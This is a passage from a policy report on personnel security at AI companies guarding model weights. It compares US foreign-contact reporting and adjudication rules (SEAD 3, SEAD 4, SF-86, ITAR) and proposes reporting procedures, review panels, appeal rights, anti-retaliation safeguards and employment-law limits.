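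The SF-86, formally the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), uses yet another wording. Clearance applicants must list foreign nationals with whom they have had "close and/or continuing contact" in the past seven years and to whom they are bound by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". A spouse's or live-in partner's ties count too. ClearanceJobs (2018) interprets this as excluding fleeting contacts and arm's-length business. However, Jones points out in *‘Bound by Affection, Influence, or Obligation’* that common interests alone can be enough, so a hobby partner may count even without personal warmth.

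The government is replacing the SF-86. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reports that the White House budget office approved a successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, and the Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026) puts the start of an internal rollout in April. The new form covers the past five years and drops "common interests". It asks about information that someone could use to influence the applicant against the US government's interests, rather than personal information in general. That is a better test for a company too, because it concerns leverage and leaves out most ordinary conversation.

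Sandia defines a "substantive contact" as an enduring personal or professional relationship that involves emotional bonds, substantial sharing of personal, business or research information, or both. Any association in which someone shares Sandia's own information also counts. The emotional-bonds criterion excludes family, but a separate item covers close relatives who move to a sensitive country.

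The differences matter for ordinary friendships. Lena, a hypothetical American engineer, has played online chess every week for three years with a Brazilian physicist. They talk about chess and, at length, about published AI papers. They have never met in person and aren't close. One evening she tells him about her brother's drug problem, which she has kept from everyone at work.

| Rule | Before she mentions her brother | Afterwards |
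|---|---|---|
| SEAD 3 as written | Probably not reportable | Reportable as an exchange of personal information |
| Industrial Security Letter 2021-02 | Not reportable | Reportable, because it meets all three conditions |
| State Department | Not reportable | Not reportable unless they have become close |
| SF-86 | Reportable because of common interests | Reportable |
| Sandia | Probably reportable because they discuss research | Reportable |

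### A definition that suits a workforce of citizens

SEAD 3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or US national, which includes green card holders who have lived in the country for decades. This definition is manageable in a government office where almost everyone is a citizen, but harder to apply at AI companies, which recruit many researchers from abroad.

If 80 of the illustrative company's 200 covered staff were not citizens, the other 120 would work with foreign nationals every day. DCSA exempts contacts that are solely part of the job, but not friendships that develop from them. If each of the 120 became friends with five of the 80, the company would receive 600 reports about people it had already screened and given access to the weights.

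The burden would also be uneven. An engineer who grew up in Ohio might have two foreign ties, while one from Toronto might have thirty, including her parents and most of her school friends. She would have to declare her Canadian husband but not an American she met last month who had begun to confide in her.

A company can avoid much of this by basing its reporting rule on where the other person lives and whom they work for. A state can threaten people within its reach whatever passport they hold, so an employee's mother who has retired to Shanghai should count as a foreign contact whether she is American or Chinese. Staff also won't have to ask their friends about citizenship, though the company must still check its rule against the law on national-origin discrimination.

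A reporting rule based on where contacts live and who employs them would miss an intelligence officer who poses as a student in San Francisco and hides his real employer. A citizenship test would catch him only if he admitted to being foreign. Under either rule, the company depends mainly on staff reporting what he asks them for.

### A procedure for employees

Covered staff could work through five steps:

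1. **Approach.** Did anyone, of any nationality, seek non-public information or access, offer money for something vague, apply pressure, or keep trying after a refusal? If so, report it the same day. Continue to step 2 if you already know the person or expect to stay in touch.
2. **Work.** Is the relationship only part of your job, and does the company already have a record of it? If so, stop.
3. **Foreign tie.** As far as you know, does the person live abroad, or work for a foreign government or an organisation it controls? If not, stop, unless you know the person only online and can't tell who they are.
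4. **Leverage.** Will the relationship probably continue, and does it involve affection, obligation, money, or private information that someone could use to put pressure on you? If so, declare it within two weeks.
5. **Change.** Update the declaration if you move in together, marry, separate or get back together, if money changes hands, or if the person moves to another country or takes a government job.

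Most cases from AI work then have a fairly clear first answer.

| Case | First answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author at a university in Paris | Nothing, if the company has a record of the project | He becomes a close friend, or asks about unpublished training methods |
| Mother in China | Declare once | She moves, or an official asks her about her child's job |
| Foreign-born colleague at the same company | Nothing | She asks for access that her job doesn't require |
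| Recruiter on LinkedIn | Nothing for an ordinary job advertisement | He asks about internal systems, or persists after a refusal |
| Paid "expert call" | Report the offer before accepting | The company approves a named client and a public topic |
| Investor | Nothing for a meeting the company arranged | He contacts an engineer privately for a technical opinion |
| Online acquaintance of unknown nationality | Nothing for casual conversation | He learns something he could use against the employee, or asks about her work |

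The co-author would probably be a reportable contact at Sandia, because he and the employee share research over a long period. An AI company can rely on its project records instead of a contact report, provided that someone has approved the collaboration and noted what the two may discuss. If the company required reports on co-authors, its most active researchers would file the most reports, mainly about people already named on their published papers.

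An employee who calls her mother in China every week needs to declare the contact only once, rather than report each call. SEAD 3 likewise requires an update only after a significant change. Whether staff declare a more distant relative should depend on how close the relationship is. The SF-86 lists 16 kinds of relative, including parents but not cousins or grandparents. Mira, the engineer who visited her family in June, would have to list her parents on the form however close they are, but her cousin only if they were close enough to meet the form's general test.

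In an expert call, a client, often an investment firm, pays someone with industry experience to answer questions by phone. An intermediary usually arranges the call and may not name the client. Many of these calls are legitimate market research, but the first question an employee shouldn't answer may come well into a pleasant conversation. She should therefore report the offer before accepting it, even if both the intermediary and the client appear to be American.

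The company should give staff a similar warning about investors. A shareholder's representative may have a right to information from the chief financial officer, but that doesn't entitle him to a private technical briefing from a storage engineer. Officials in Victoria needn't report formal meetings that have minutes, but should report anyone who then seeks social contact outside those meetings.

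DCSA's conditions leave a gap for the online acquaintance. Under the personal-information test, an employee who doesn't know his nationality has no duty to report their exchange, however much he has learned about her, so he could avoid being reported by not telling her where he is from. In The Foreign Service Journal (2005), a US diplomat recalled corresponding online for months with a foreign woman before meeting her, and assuming that "contact" meant a face-to-face encounter. The diplomat complained that security officials had not defined the word, yet concluded that contact with two foreign nationals had created a risk of coercion. SEAD 3 has since made clear that an online relationship can count. Some intelligence agencies go further and require staff to report even passive social media connections, which ClearanceJobs called "arguably overkill but at least a clear requirement".

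### How many declarations to expect

The first round of declarations is the largest because it covers relationships that already exist. If 100 covered staff have ten foreign ties each, a rule that covers them all produces:

100 staff × 10 ties = 1,000 first reports

A threshold that leaves only three ties each produces:

100 staff × 3 ties = 300 first reports

At an hour per report, the narrower rule saves 700 hours. For all 200 of the illustrative company's covered staff, the narrower rule would take 600 hours and the wider rule 2,000, which is more than an analyst works in a year. The company could start with its 40 custodians. Their 120 declarations would take about three weeks, and the company would soon learn from them which instructions staff misunderstand.

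The narrower rule leaves 700 ties among the 100 staff unrecorded, and one of them could matter. For example, a former classmate whom an engineer hasn't declared might write to ask who approves transfers of the weights. That message would count as a suspicious approach, so an engineer who follows the rule would report it. The wider rule would give the security team the classmate's name earlier, but in a list of 1,000 names.

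Each declaration also puts someone else's details in a company file. SEAD 3 requires a foreign contact's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the relationship and its current status, and the length and frequency of contact. A company could collect just the name, country, employer and kind of relationship, and ask for more only if the case requires it.

When the State Department adopted its SEAD 3 rules in January 2022, staff didn't have to report events from before the change, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *New Contact Reporting Requirements* (2022). They had already listed their older ties on clearance forms. A company could also skip an initial round of reports on existing contacts, but if it had never asked its staff about them, it would know nothing about a custodian's closest relationships until one of them changed.

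### Every country or a list

The State Department has tried both limiting prompt reporting to contacts from certain countries and requiring it for all countries. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) describes a rule under which staff reported people from "critical threat" countries who tried to establish recurring contact or sought an unusually close relationship. Staff could wait until their next clearance form to report close ties to people from other countries. Since 2022, they have had to promptly report new relationships that meet the criteria, whatever the country. For personal travel, the department kept a country list, requiring reports only for countries with critical-threat posts.

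Staff also had trouble using the list of countries of concern. The Foreign Service Journal called it difficult to access in 2005, and Papp (2009), writing for the diplomats' association, referred members to a classified version, which they could not check at a social event. In the Journal in 2007, the diplomat David Firestein quoted six terms for these countries, none of which the department's manual defined, and wondered whether they all meant the same places.

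An AI company can show staff its list, so secrecy need not be a problem. A list would also reduce the number of reports. If 60 of the 300 declarations involved listed countries, requiring reports only for those countries would save 240 hours, or 15 per cent of an analyst's year. But the rule would single out staff with family in those countries and miss approaches through people from anywhere else, as a country list for travel would.

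Saving 240 hours doesn't seem worth either problem. It would be better to use one threshold for every country and have the analyst consider the country when deciding what to do with a report. A country list is easier to justify when it concerns something a government does, as in Sandia's rule on state-sponsored talent programmes. An engineer can report an offer from such a programme without naming any friends.

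### Why people stay silent

Some employees don't report a foreign contact because they are ashamed, for example of an affair or of having sent money to someone whose identity turned out to be fake. Others fear for their jobs or don't want to give a friend's name to a security department. Many don't know that the relationship has to be reported.

Some of the confusion comes from officials. In its answers for employees, ODNI treats any foreign roommate as reportable, but SEAD 3 requires a report only from people in Top Secret or equivalent posts, and only when the roommate lives with them for more than 30 days. Bigley has met security officers who insisted that Secret clearance holders report a marriage, although SEAD 3 requires this only at the higher level. Agencies may add their own rules, but staff need to see those rules to follow them.

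The State Department's experience suggests that confusion and fear can combine. The diplomats' association had seen members formally reprimanded for unreported contacts, and The Foreign Service Journal (2006) described careers still ending over them, as they had in the Cold War. In The Foreign Service Journal (2007), Firestein quoted an association official who believed that the rules had tripped up "hundreds of loyal" staff. Firestein also accused security officials of enforcing duties that were not in the manual, and objected that one office acted as both investigator and judge (The Foreign Service Journal (2007)). These complaints come from the employees' side and are not supported by a count of cases.

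Most worryingly, Firestein claims that hostile intelligence services exploited the unclear rules to entrap and pressure diplomats. Someone who thinks she may have broken a rule but is afraid to ask has a secret that a blackmailer can use, even if the relationship was harmless to begin with.

Staff can also report to the wrong place. Jones describes a 2024 appeal by a contractor employee who had reported a foreign relationship to his employer in California and ended it in 2018 on an FBI agent's advice. He later resumed it without telling his new employer in Virginia. The appeal board upheld the denial of his clearance, partly because he still had a duty to report the relationship to the second company, even though the FBI knew about it and he had reported it to the first. An AI company should ask new staff about their foreign relationships even if they reported them to a previous employer.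 It should also accept reports made to a manager or to human resources, and pass them to the security team itself.

An amnesty would make it easier for staff to report relationships they have kept secret. For the first 90 days, the company could promise not to discipline anyone for declaring a relationship late. After that, the promise could cover only people who come forward before the security team asks about the relationship, because otherwise staff would have little reason to report on time. The amnesty should not cover giving away secrets, and the company can't promise that access will stay the same, because the relationship may pose a real risk. The company should say this at the start, or staff may see the amnesty as a trap once someone loses access after reporting late.

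Staff also need someone other than their managers to consult, such as an outside lawyer whom the company pays to answer questions. An engineer could describe her situation without giving her name and find out whether she has to declare it. The lawyer should explain beforehand what he can't keep confidential, for example a threat to someone's life or a theft in progress. He should have no part in investigating her or in deciding whether she keeps her access.

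A short annual questionnaire makes it easier for staff to raise an awkward subject, because a question like "Has anyone you know abroad asked about your work this year?" is easier to respond to than a general instruction to report concerns. The company can also publish totals, such as how many declarations led to no change in access. If nearly all of them did, staff who fear for their jobs would have some evidence against the rumours.

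Unreported contacts are hard to count, but mail logs are one way to check for them. Suppose a fake conference organiser writes to 30 covered staff and six report him. The reporting rate is 20 per cent, although some of the other 24 may have deleted the message unread. The logs also show who replied without reporting him, and the security team should speak to those people first.

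## Assessing reports and deciding on access

Most reports will need only a thank-you and an entry in the file. One analyst can read every report and close these simple cases herself. She should take the rest to a small group, because limiting someone's access affects their work and raises legal questions, and an analyst working alone may think only about the threat.

### Who reads the reports

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends that private companies use multi-disciplinary teams to manage insider threats. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, written by lawyers at the firm Covington, describes the agency's January 2026 guidance. The suggested members include insider-threat analysts, human resources, lawyers, information security, physical security and operations. The team can also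 call on police, investigators and mental health professionals from outside the company. The agency's September guide also includes privacy staff, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

At the illustrative company, five people would be enough: the analyst, an engineer who can read the access logs, an employment lawyer, a personnel officer and an independent member. The first four answer to executives whom an employee may have criticised, so the independent member should come from outside the company, on a fixed contract that the head of security can't end. She should not be the lawyer who gives staff confidential advice about what to declare. She needs to see every case where the company proposes to limit someone's access, and a random sample of the cases the analyst closed.

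The group should combine a report with other records only to answer a particular question. Suppose an engineer reports that a stranger asked her where the company keeps backups of the weights. The analyst can check whether colleagues got the same message, whether the engineer's account has opened the backups since, and whether anyone has tried to reset her password. These checks may well protect her, since someone else could be using her credentials.

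Personnel records are especially important because disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes, according to advice from NIST, the US standards institute, reproduced in the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues. NIST also warns that using these records raises serious privacy concerns, so the personnel officer should answer only narrow questions, such as whether the engineer knows she is about to lose her job, and not share the rest of the file. DCSA offers contractors' insider-threat staff a course on privacy and civil liberties, and a company could require similar training for all five members.

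### Why a report counts in the employee's favour

A report is not evidence of wrongdoing, because the rules require honest staff to file one, and an engineer selling secrets would presumably not report her contact with the buyer.

Suppose two engineers receive the same suspicious offer, and one reports it while the other deletes it. The company now has a file on the engineer who reported the offer and doesn't know that the other was approached. If the file counts against her, she probably won't report the next offer.

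A report can still reveal a real risk. If an engineer reports that officials have threatened her brother, the threat may endanger the weights even if she is honest. The company needs to deal with the pressure on her but has no reason to doubt her character.

Reports by colleagues need more caution, since the author may be mistaken or bear a grudge. The group should look for independent evidence for such a report before limiting anyone's access.

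### How the US government weighs foreign ties

Adjudication means weighing what is known about a person to decide whether to grant, limit or withdraw access. US government rules contain two detailed public tests that a company can consult.

Agencies use Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), to decide who may have a clearance or hold a sensitive position. Under its "whole-person concept", an adjudicator considers all reliable information about someone, good and bad, against 13 guidelines. Factors include how serious and recent any misconduct was, whether the person acted voluntarily, and how easily someone could pressure them.

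Guideline B covers foreign influence. A foreign relative, friend or business partner raises a concern if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of manipulation or coercion. So can a foreign business or property, or a person who shares the employee's home, whatever that person's citizenship. Failing to report a foreign tie when the rules require it is a concern in its own right. An adjudicator can set these concerns aside under any of six mitigating conditions:

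- The people involved, their jobs and their country make it unlikely that the employee will have to choose between them and the United States.
- The foreign tie is very weak, or the employee's ties to the United States are so deep that she would resolve any conflict in its favour.
- The contact is too casual and infrequent to create much risk.
- The contact is on government business, or the agency has approved it.
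- The employee promptly reported contacts, requests or threats as her agency required.
- Any foreign property or business is too minor or routine for someone to use as leverage.

Guideline C covers foreign preference, meaning conduct that favours another country over the United States. Dual citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself, but hiding a foreign passport or taking a job with a foreign government might. Mitigating conditions include foreign citizenship acquired by birth or through parents, if there is no other sign of preference, and foreign government work that US law authorised.

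These guidelines leave a lot to judgement. In a Department of Defense (2017) case, an applicant's ties to Afghanistan raised concerns under Guideline B, but the applicant still won access to sensitive information. In another Guideline B case, the administrative judge Robert Coacher (2022) denied a clearance after finding that the applicant had not overcome the concerns. Adjudicators must also resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant can be denied access without having done anything wrong.

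### The "substantive contacts" screen

Private employers apply the second test themselves. It comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of US defence equipment and technical data. Section 126.18, in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, covers foreign companies that receive such items and employ people from third countries. The section doesn't apply to American AI companies, but they could use the same test.

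A foreign employer can rely on a host-government clearance or do its own screening of the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business relationships, and a home or source of income there. The employee must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the employer must keep the screening records for five years.

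Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone from access, but an employee with substantive contacts in certain countries is presumed to pose a risk of diversion, meaning the goods or data may reach someone unauthorised. Only the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) can decide otherwise. As of January 2025, FindLaw listed those countries as Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Russia was on a separate list, so contacts there called for screening but didn't trigger the presumption. An AI company that copied the list would therefore presume a risk from an employee's close friend in Venezuela but not from one in Russia.

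The Department of State introduced the screen in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) and explained in that notice that it did not mean to deny access over family contacts that posed no risk of diversion. Contact with a government official or agent would require closer scrutiny, even if that person was a relative. Employees would have to disclose their travel fully, and employers would assess it case by case.

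One commenter wanted to keep judging employees by nationality or place of birth, and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department replied that the change would not have affected these cases, because all three were naturalised US citizens, and that all three would have failed the new test anyway. The second claim is easier to make in hindsight, because an employer can screen only the contacts it knows about, and a spy has good reason to hide them.

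Employers have long experience of making these decisions. DDTC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2011) calls the test a "discretionary standard" that a company should try to apply itself before asking the government for help. The Department of State's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates that 10,000 organisations will each spend ten hours on the plans and records. These estimates cover paperwork and don't show that the screen prevents diversion.

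### Both tests applied to Mira

As a test case, suppose that Mira, the hypothetical custodian who visited her parents in June, is a naturalised American who kept her first citizenship. Her parents are retired, and their country is on the presumption list. She has declared everything in the table.

| Fact | SEAD 4 | Section 126.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents abroad, whom she calls every week | A concern if a state could use them to pressure her; it helps that they have no official role | Continuing contact with nationals of a listed country, though family ties alone needn't bar her |
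| Husband is a citizen of that country | A concern only if sharing a home with him creates a heightened risk | Also continuing contact |
| Cousin at a state university asked whether her employer hires abroad | The group needs to know why he asked | Closer scrutiny if he is an official or agent |
| Yearly visits | What happened there matters more than the visit | Regular travel, assessed case by case |
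| Second citizenship | Not disqualifying by itself | Not a bar by itself |
| Likely result | Keeps access, perhaps with conditions | Depends on whether her family ties count as "substantive"; if they do, only DDTC can lift the presumption |

The analyst asks Mira about the cousin, and she explains that he wants a job and has written to six foreign companies, including two that have nothing to do with AI. Her explanation is easy to check, and with her sister and career in the United States, she would probably keep her access under SEAD 4. If an official had suggested the question to the cousin, the group would have to consider whether someone was preparing an approach.

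Just Security proposes that AI companies use both tests. Staff who query unreleased models or run evaluations for dangerous capabilities would face the substantive-contacts review. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face a review based on SEAD 4. The SEAD 4-based review seems right for the illustrative company's 40 custodians. Any of the other 160 who could copy weights by running code belongs with the custodians.

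A private company should make two changes to SEAD 4 before using it. Guideline C tests preference for the United States, but a Canadian engineer can prefer Canada and still protect her employer's weights, so the company should instead ask whether a foreign tie conflicts with her duty to protect them. The company should also limit the rule that doubt is resolved in favour of security. It can apply the rule to weight access, since the employee can do other work in the meantime, but it should resolve doubt about her job and reputation in her favour.

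The contacts screen is quicker to apply and makes a useful checklist. But a company that also copied the presumption would need to name someone who could overrule it, because the company has no equivalent of DDTC to ask about model weights.

### Most flags will be false

Suppose the company also uses a warning rule that combines reports with logs and flags anyone whose pattern looks unusual. One of the 200 covered staff is compromised. The rule catches 60 per cent of compromised people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent ones over a year:

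1 compromised × 60% = 0.6 correct flags  
199 innocent × 5% = 9.95 false flags  
0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 9.95) = about 6%

On average, the rule flags about 10.6 people, and a flag is right about 6 per cent of the time. Most flags are wrong, even though the rule looks accurate, because innocent staff outnumber compromised ones by 199 to one. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about ten innocent people a year and still have a 40 per cent chance of keeping the spy.

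Reducing false alarms makes each flag much more reliable. If the rule wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of innocent staff, it would produce 1.99 false flags, and a flag would be right about 23 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the company could keep the original rule but wait for a second, independent warning sign of the same quality. On average, both signs would appear for 0.36 compromised people and about 0.5 innocent ones, so the pair would be right 42 per cent of the time. But the company would catch the compromised employee only 36 per cent of the time. Warning signs are also seldom independent, because someone with parents abroad will have both more foreign trips and more foreign contacts.

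All these figures apply only if somebody is compromised. If the chance of that in a given year is only one in ten, the original rule is right about 0.6 per cent of the time.

The company should first respond to a flag with steps that it can reverse and that disrupt the employee little. The analyst can look for an ordinary explanation in the records and then ask the employee. For example, a late-night download may turn out to be a scheduled job, and the matter can end after a ten-minute conversation.

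### Responses, from advice to the police

The table ranks responses by severity. The triggers and time limits are suggestions.

| Response | What triggers it | How the company reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A reported approach, or a foreign tie with no sign of pressure | The employee can read and correct the note on file |
| Closer monitoring | An unexplained fact, such as a contact whose employer doesn't exist | Ends after 30 days unless the group renews it |
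| A second person for all sensitive actions | A credible approach aimed at her access, or a tie that a state could exploit | The independent member checks every three months |
| Suspension of weight access on full pay | A threat, stolen credentials, or serious activity in the logs that nobody can explain | Written reasons in two working days; a review in ten |
| Reassignment at the same pay | A lasting risk that conditions can't manage | Appeal beforehand; a fresh review after a year |
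| Dismissal | Proven serious misconduct, such as taking data or hiding payments | A hearing and an appeal |
| Referral to the authorities | Evidence of a crime, or danger to someone | The lawyer and independent member agree first, except in an emergency |

The company doesn't have to work through these in order. If the logs show an account copying weights, the duty officer should suspend the account within minutes and investigate afterwards. A frightened employee may want to speak to the FBI on the first day.

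CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* advises taking measures when an assessment suggests that someone has the "interest, motive, and ability" to cause harm. Their access gives all 200 covered staff the ability, so the group should look for signs of interest and motive in what a person has done, and should never treat a foreign surname or birthplace as grounds for a response. ODNI's *Insider Threat Mitigation for US Critical Infrastructure* (2024) also recommends focusing on behaviour.

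The hardest choice is often between a second person and suspension. Suppose that two weeks' suspension costs the company $20,000 in lost work and that a theft would cost it $100 million. If a flagged engineer has a 6 per cent chance of being compromised, and a compromised engineer has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights in those two weeks, suspension prevents an expected loss of $60,000:

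6% × 1% × $100 million = $60,000

On those figures, suspending every flagged engineer would pay for itself, but the calculation leaves out the effect on reporting. Staff who notice that reports lead to suspensions may stop reporting, and the company would then lose warnings that may be worth more than $60,000. Requiring a second person for actions the engineer could normally take alone removes much of the same risk and lets her keep working. The company should suspend her only on stronger evidence, or when a threat makes her access dangerous to her.

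SEAD 4 also allows outcomes between full access and none. An adjudicator can recommend that someone keep their access with a warning, or with measures that manage the particular risk.

Dismissal is a poor response to an employee's foreign tie. A dismissed engineer still knows the company's training methods, and a foreign intelligence service gains a target who needs money and has a grievance. If the company must dismiss someone for misconduct, it should plan the day of the dismissal with its lawyers and personnel staff. CISA's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024) covers rating the risk, controlling access to buildings and computers, dealing with remote workers, and staying alert after the person has left. CISA added material on such departures to its main insider threat guide in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat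 Guide*.

### How an employee can challenge a decision

In clearance cases like those above, the Defense Department first sends the person a "statement of reasons" listing its concerns. The person answers and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The applicant with Afghan ties answered in 18 days. In Coacher's case, more than 19 months passed between the statement and the decision.

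A company can copy the written reasons and the hearing, but it needs to move much faster, since an engineer suspended for 19 months has in practice lost her job. It could give her a written explanation within two working days, hear her answer within a week, and decide within ten working days of the suspension. She should be able to bring a lawyer or a colleague to the hearing. If the company misses the ten-day deadline, her access should return automatically unless the independent member agrees to an extension.

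The explanation has to be specific enough for the employee to answer. She cannot answer "concerns about foreign contacts", but if the company tells her "On 3 September your account opened the backup store twice, and you have not told us why", she can point to the maintenance ticket. The company may need to withhold the name of a colleague who reported her, or a detail that would reveal how an alarm works. The independent member should see whatever is withheld and confirm that the company has a good reason for withholding it.

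Someone who didn't take part in the first decision should hear the appeal and have the power to restore access. Executives may dislike letting an outsider restore weight access to someone the head of security distrusts. They could keep the right to overrule the reviewer if they give the board written reasons. Courts defer far less to companies' access decisions than to the government's clearance decisions, so a record of a fair hearing also helps the company.

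### Helping someone under pressure

Suppose that in October an official visits Mira's parents and tells them their pension depends on her. He wants a list of the people who approve transfers of the weights. Mira's mother calls her in tears, and Mira calls the duty officer.

The officer first thanks her and asks whether anyone is in immediate danger. He tells her not to send anything and not to threaten or confront the official. She keeps the messages and writes down what her mother said. The company suspends her access that night on full pay and tells her colleagues that she is on leave. It also gives her a lawyer of her own, because the company's lawyer represents the company.

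The group and Mira then discuss whether to go to the FBI. Unlike the company, agents may recognise the official's methods or know of others he has approached. But Mira may fear that contacting the FBI will make things worse for her parents. Unless the law requires a report or someone's life is at risk, the company should give her a few days to decide with her lawyer. In the meantime, it can tell the authorities about the official's methods without naming her, if the details wouldn't identify her.

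Suspending the employee's access protects the weights, but the official may not believe she has lost it, or may punish her parents because she is no longer useful to him. The FBI or an outside specialist may be able to advise her on what to tell her parents. The company can also pay for a counsellor, help her parents find a local lawyer, and help with travel if they want to leave. None of this guarantees their safety.

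If Mira had already sent the list, the company should still want her to call. Security Executive Agent guidelines give credit to people who voluntarily report a problem, seek help, and take steps to make themselves less vulnerable to duress. The company could promise that prompt disclosure of something done under threat won't by itself lead to dismissal. It can't promise that prosecutors will take the same view, so she should speak to her lawyer before giving a full account.

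When the threat has passed, the employee may get her access back or may prefer a job without it. If the company moves her for its own reasons, it should protect her pay and seniority.

### Retaliation against critics

A company could use these reporting rules to punish employees who criticise it. Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that executives hid a failed safety test. A week later, the security team finds that she was three weeks late in reporting a friendship with someone in Berlin, and suspends her. She did break the rule, but nobody would have looked for the breach if she hadn't gone to the regulator.

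False flags would give an executive who wanted to be rid of a critic a fair chance of finding such a pretext. With a 5 per cent false-flag rate each year, about 45 of the 199 innocent staff would have at least one flag on file after five years if the flags fell at random. The company should therefore delete a flag once the group has explained it.

Some warning signs also tend to point towards critics. Someone who repeatedly complains that the company is neglecting safety can look disgruntled and may well be in conflict with colleagues, and NIST links both behaviours to some insider crimes. The group should exclude complaints to managers, regulators and lawmakers from its warning signs. Staff should not have to report contact with a regulator, a lawyer or a trade union, and an ordinary conversation with a journalist shouldn't count as a suspicious approach. Staff should still report any request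 for credentials from someone claiming to be a journalist.

Three further safeguards would make retaliation harder:

- The independent member keeps a confidential list of people who have recently made complaints. The security team can't see it. If it proposes to restrict someone on the list, she sends the case to an outside reviewer.
- Nobody whom the employee has accused takes part in the case.
- The company compares its proposal with earlier cases. If four other people declared friendships late and got a reminder, the engineer with the friend in Berlin should get a reminder too.

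These safeguards shouldn't give complainants immunity. A spy could file a complaint for protection, so the company must still be able to suspend anyone whose account is copying weights. The outside reviewer should then look at the evidence within a day or two.

### Contact records in unrelated decisions

A less dramatic but probably more common misuse is letting reported information influence ordinary personnel decisions. A manager choosing a team leader might hear that one candidate has family in China and quietly pick the other. Someone preparing redundancies might ask which engineers are "complicated" from a security point of view. Neither use has anything to do with protecting the weights. The next section covers the legal limits on using the data this way.

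The simplest safeguard is to keep the contents of reports from managers. If the group restricts an engineer's access, her manager needs to know which tasks she can't do and until when, but not what she reported about her brother. CISA likewise recommends strict confidentiality and sharing information only with people who need it, according to Inside Privacy.

The personnel officer is the most likely source of a leak, because he also helps to decide promotions and dismissals. He can bring relevant facts from personnel files into the group, but he should not take contact records out. If an employee he knows from a contact case comes up for promotion, a colleague should handle the promotion. Anyone who searches the contact files should enter a case number, and the independent member should check a sample of the access log each quarter for searches without one.

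She could also check whether covered staff who have declared foreign ties get promotions and pay rises at the same rate as those who haven't. With 200 people, a gap in one year could easily be chance. If the gap persists for three or four years, she should ask the managers to explain it case by case.

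## What employment and privacy law allows a private firm

An AI company that asks its engineers about their travel and foreign contacts does so only as their employer, without the statutory authority that government agencies have to question people with clearances. General workplace laws limit what the company may ask and how it may use the answers. The table assumes that the company is in California.

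| Subject | US government, for people with clearances | AI company, for its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | Searches them before granting access and continuously afterwards | Can buy a background check with notice and written permission; can't use most arrests that led to no conviction |
| Tax data | Can make an applicant authorise the release of tax records | Sees only what the employee agrees to release |
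| Travel data | Holds border-crossing records; requires written consent to obtain travel records from private firms | Knows the trips it books and those that staff report |
| Intelligence holdings | Checks names against classified databases | Has public sources, such as sanctions lists |
| Polygraphs | Some agencies require them | Can almost never request one |
| Lying | Up to five years in prison for a wilful, material lie | Discipline or dismissal |
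| Leaving the country | Can disapprove a trip and withdraw the clearance of someone who goes anyway; can revoke a passport in narrow cases | Can suspend access to the weights, but can't stop anyone boarding a plane |

Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited". A company that uses a long disclosure form collects many claims that it has few ways to check.

A private company is freer than a government agency in some respects. The US Constitution's limits on searches and on punishing speech bind the government, not private employers. Most American employees also work "at will", meaning that either side can end the job without giving a reason. A company could remove an engineer's access to systems that hold model weights without a hearing, provided its reason isn't one the law forbids. Of the forbidden reasons, national origin is the one most likely to arise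 in a reporting programme.

### National origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code (2020) is a narrower law about immigration and hiring.

| | Title VII | Section 1324b |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden reasons | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Citizenship status; also national origin, where Title VII doesn't apply |
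| Who can claim | Employees and applicants in the United States | For citizenship status: US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and some green card holders |
| Decisions covered | All of them, including assignments and discipline | Hiring, recruitment for a fee, and dismissal |

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. Its *Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016) defines such discrimination to include treating someone worse because of her ancestry, a mistaken belief about her origin, or her spouse's national origin. An engineer from Ohio therefore has a claim if the company removes her access to the weights because her husband is Chinese. A candidate for team leader also has a claim if a manager passes her over because she has family in China. If the manager learned about the family from the contact file, the file becomes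 evidence against the company.

Title VII forbids distinctions based on citizenship only if they have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin, according to an informal letter from staff lawyers at the EEOC (2004). Section 1324b protects some workers against citizenship discrimination, but green card holders lose that protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, and engineers on work visas never have it. Section 1981, an older civil rights law, may help both groups. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a case brought by an American who said that Meta preferred visa holders, the federal appeals court for California held that section 1981 forbids citizenship discrimination in hiring.

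A discriminatory transfer can violate Title VII even if the employee's pay stays the same. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer as discriminatory must show "some harm" to a term or condition of her job, but the harm need not be significant. Moving an employee with access to model weights to other work at the same salary because of her national origin could easily meet that standard.

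### The security exceptions

The exceptions in both laws that might seem to cover the protection of model weights do not, as worded, apply to a programme that a company adopts by itself.

The EEOC wrote its letter to a firm that carried passports for customers. The State Department had told the firm to use only US citizens for the work. The EEOC said such a rule doesn't violate Title VII if a federal statute or executive order imposes it in the interest of national security. A company's own belief that its work matters to national security is not enough.

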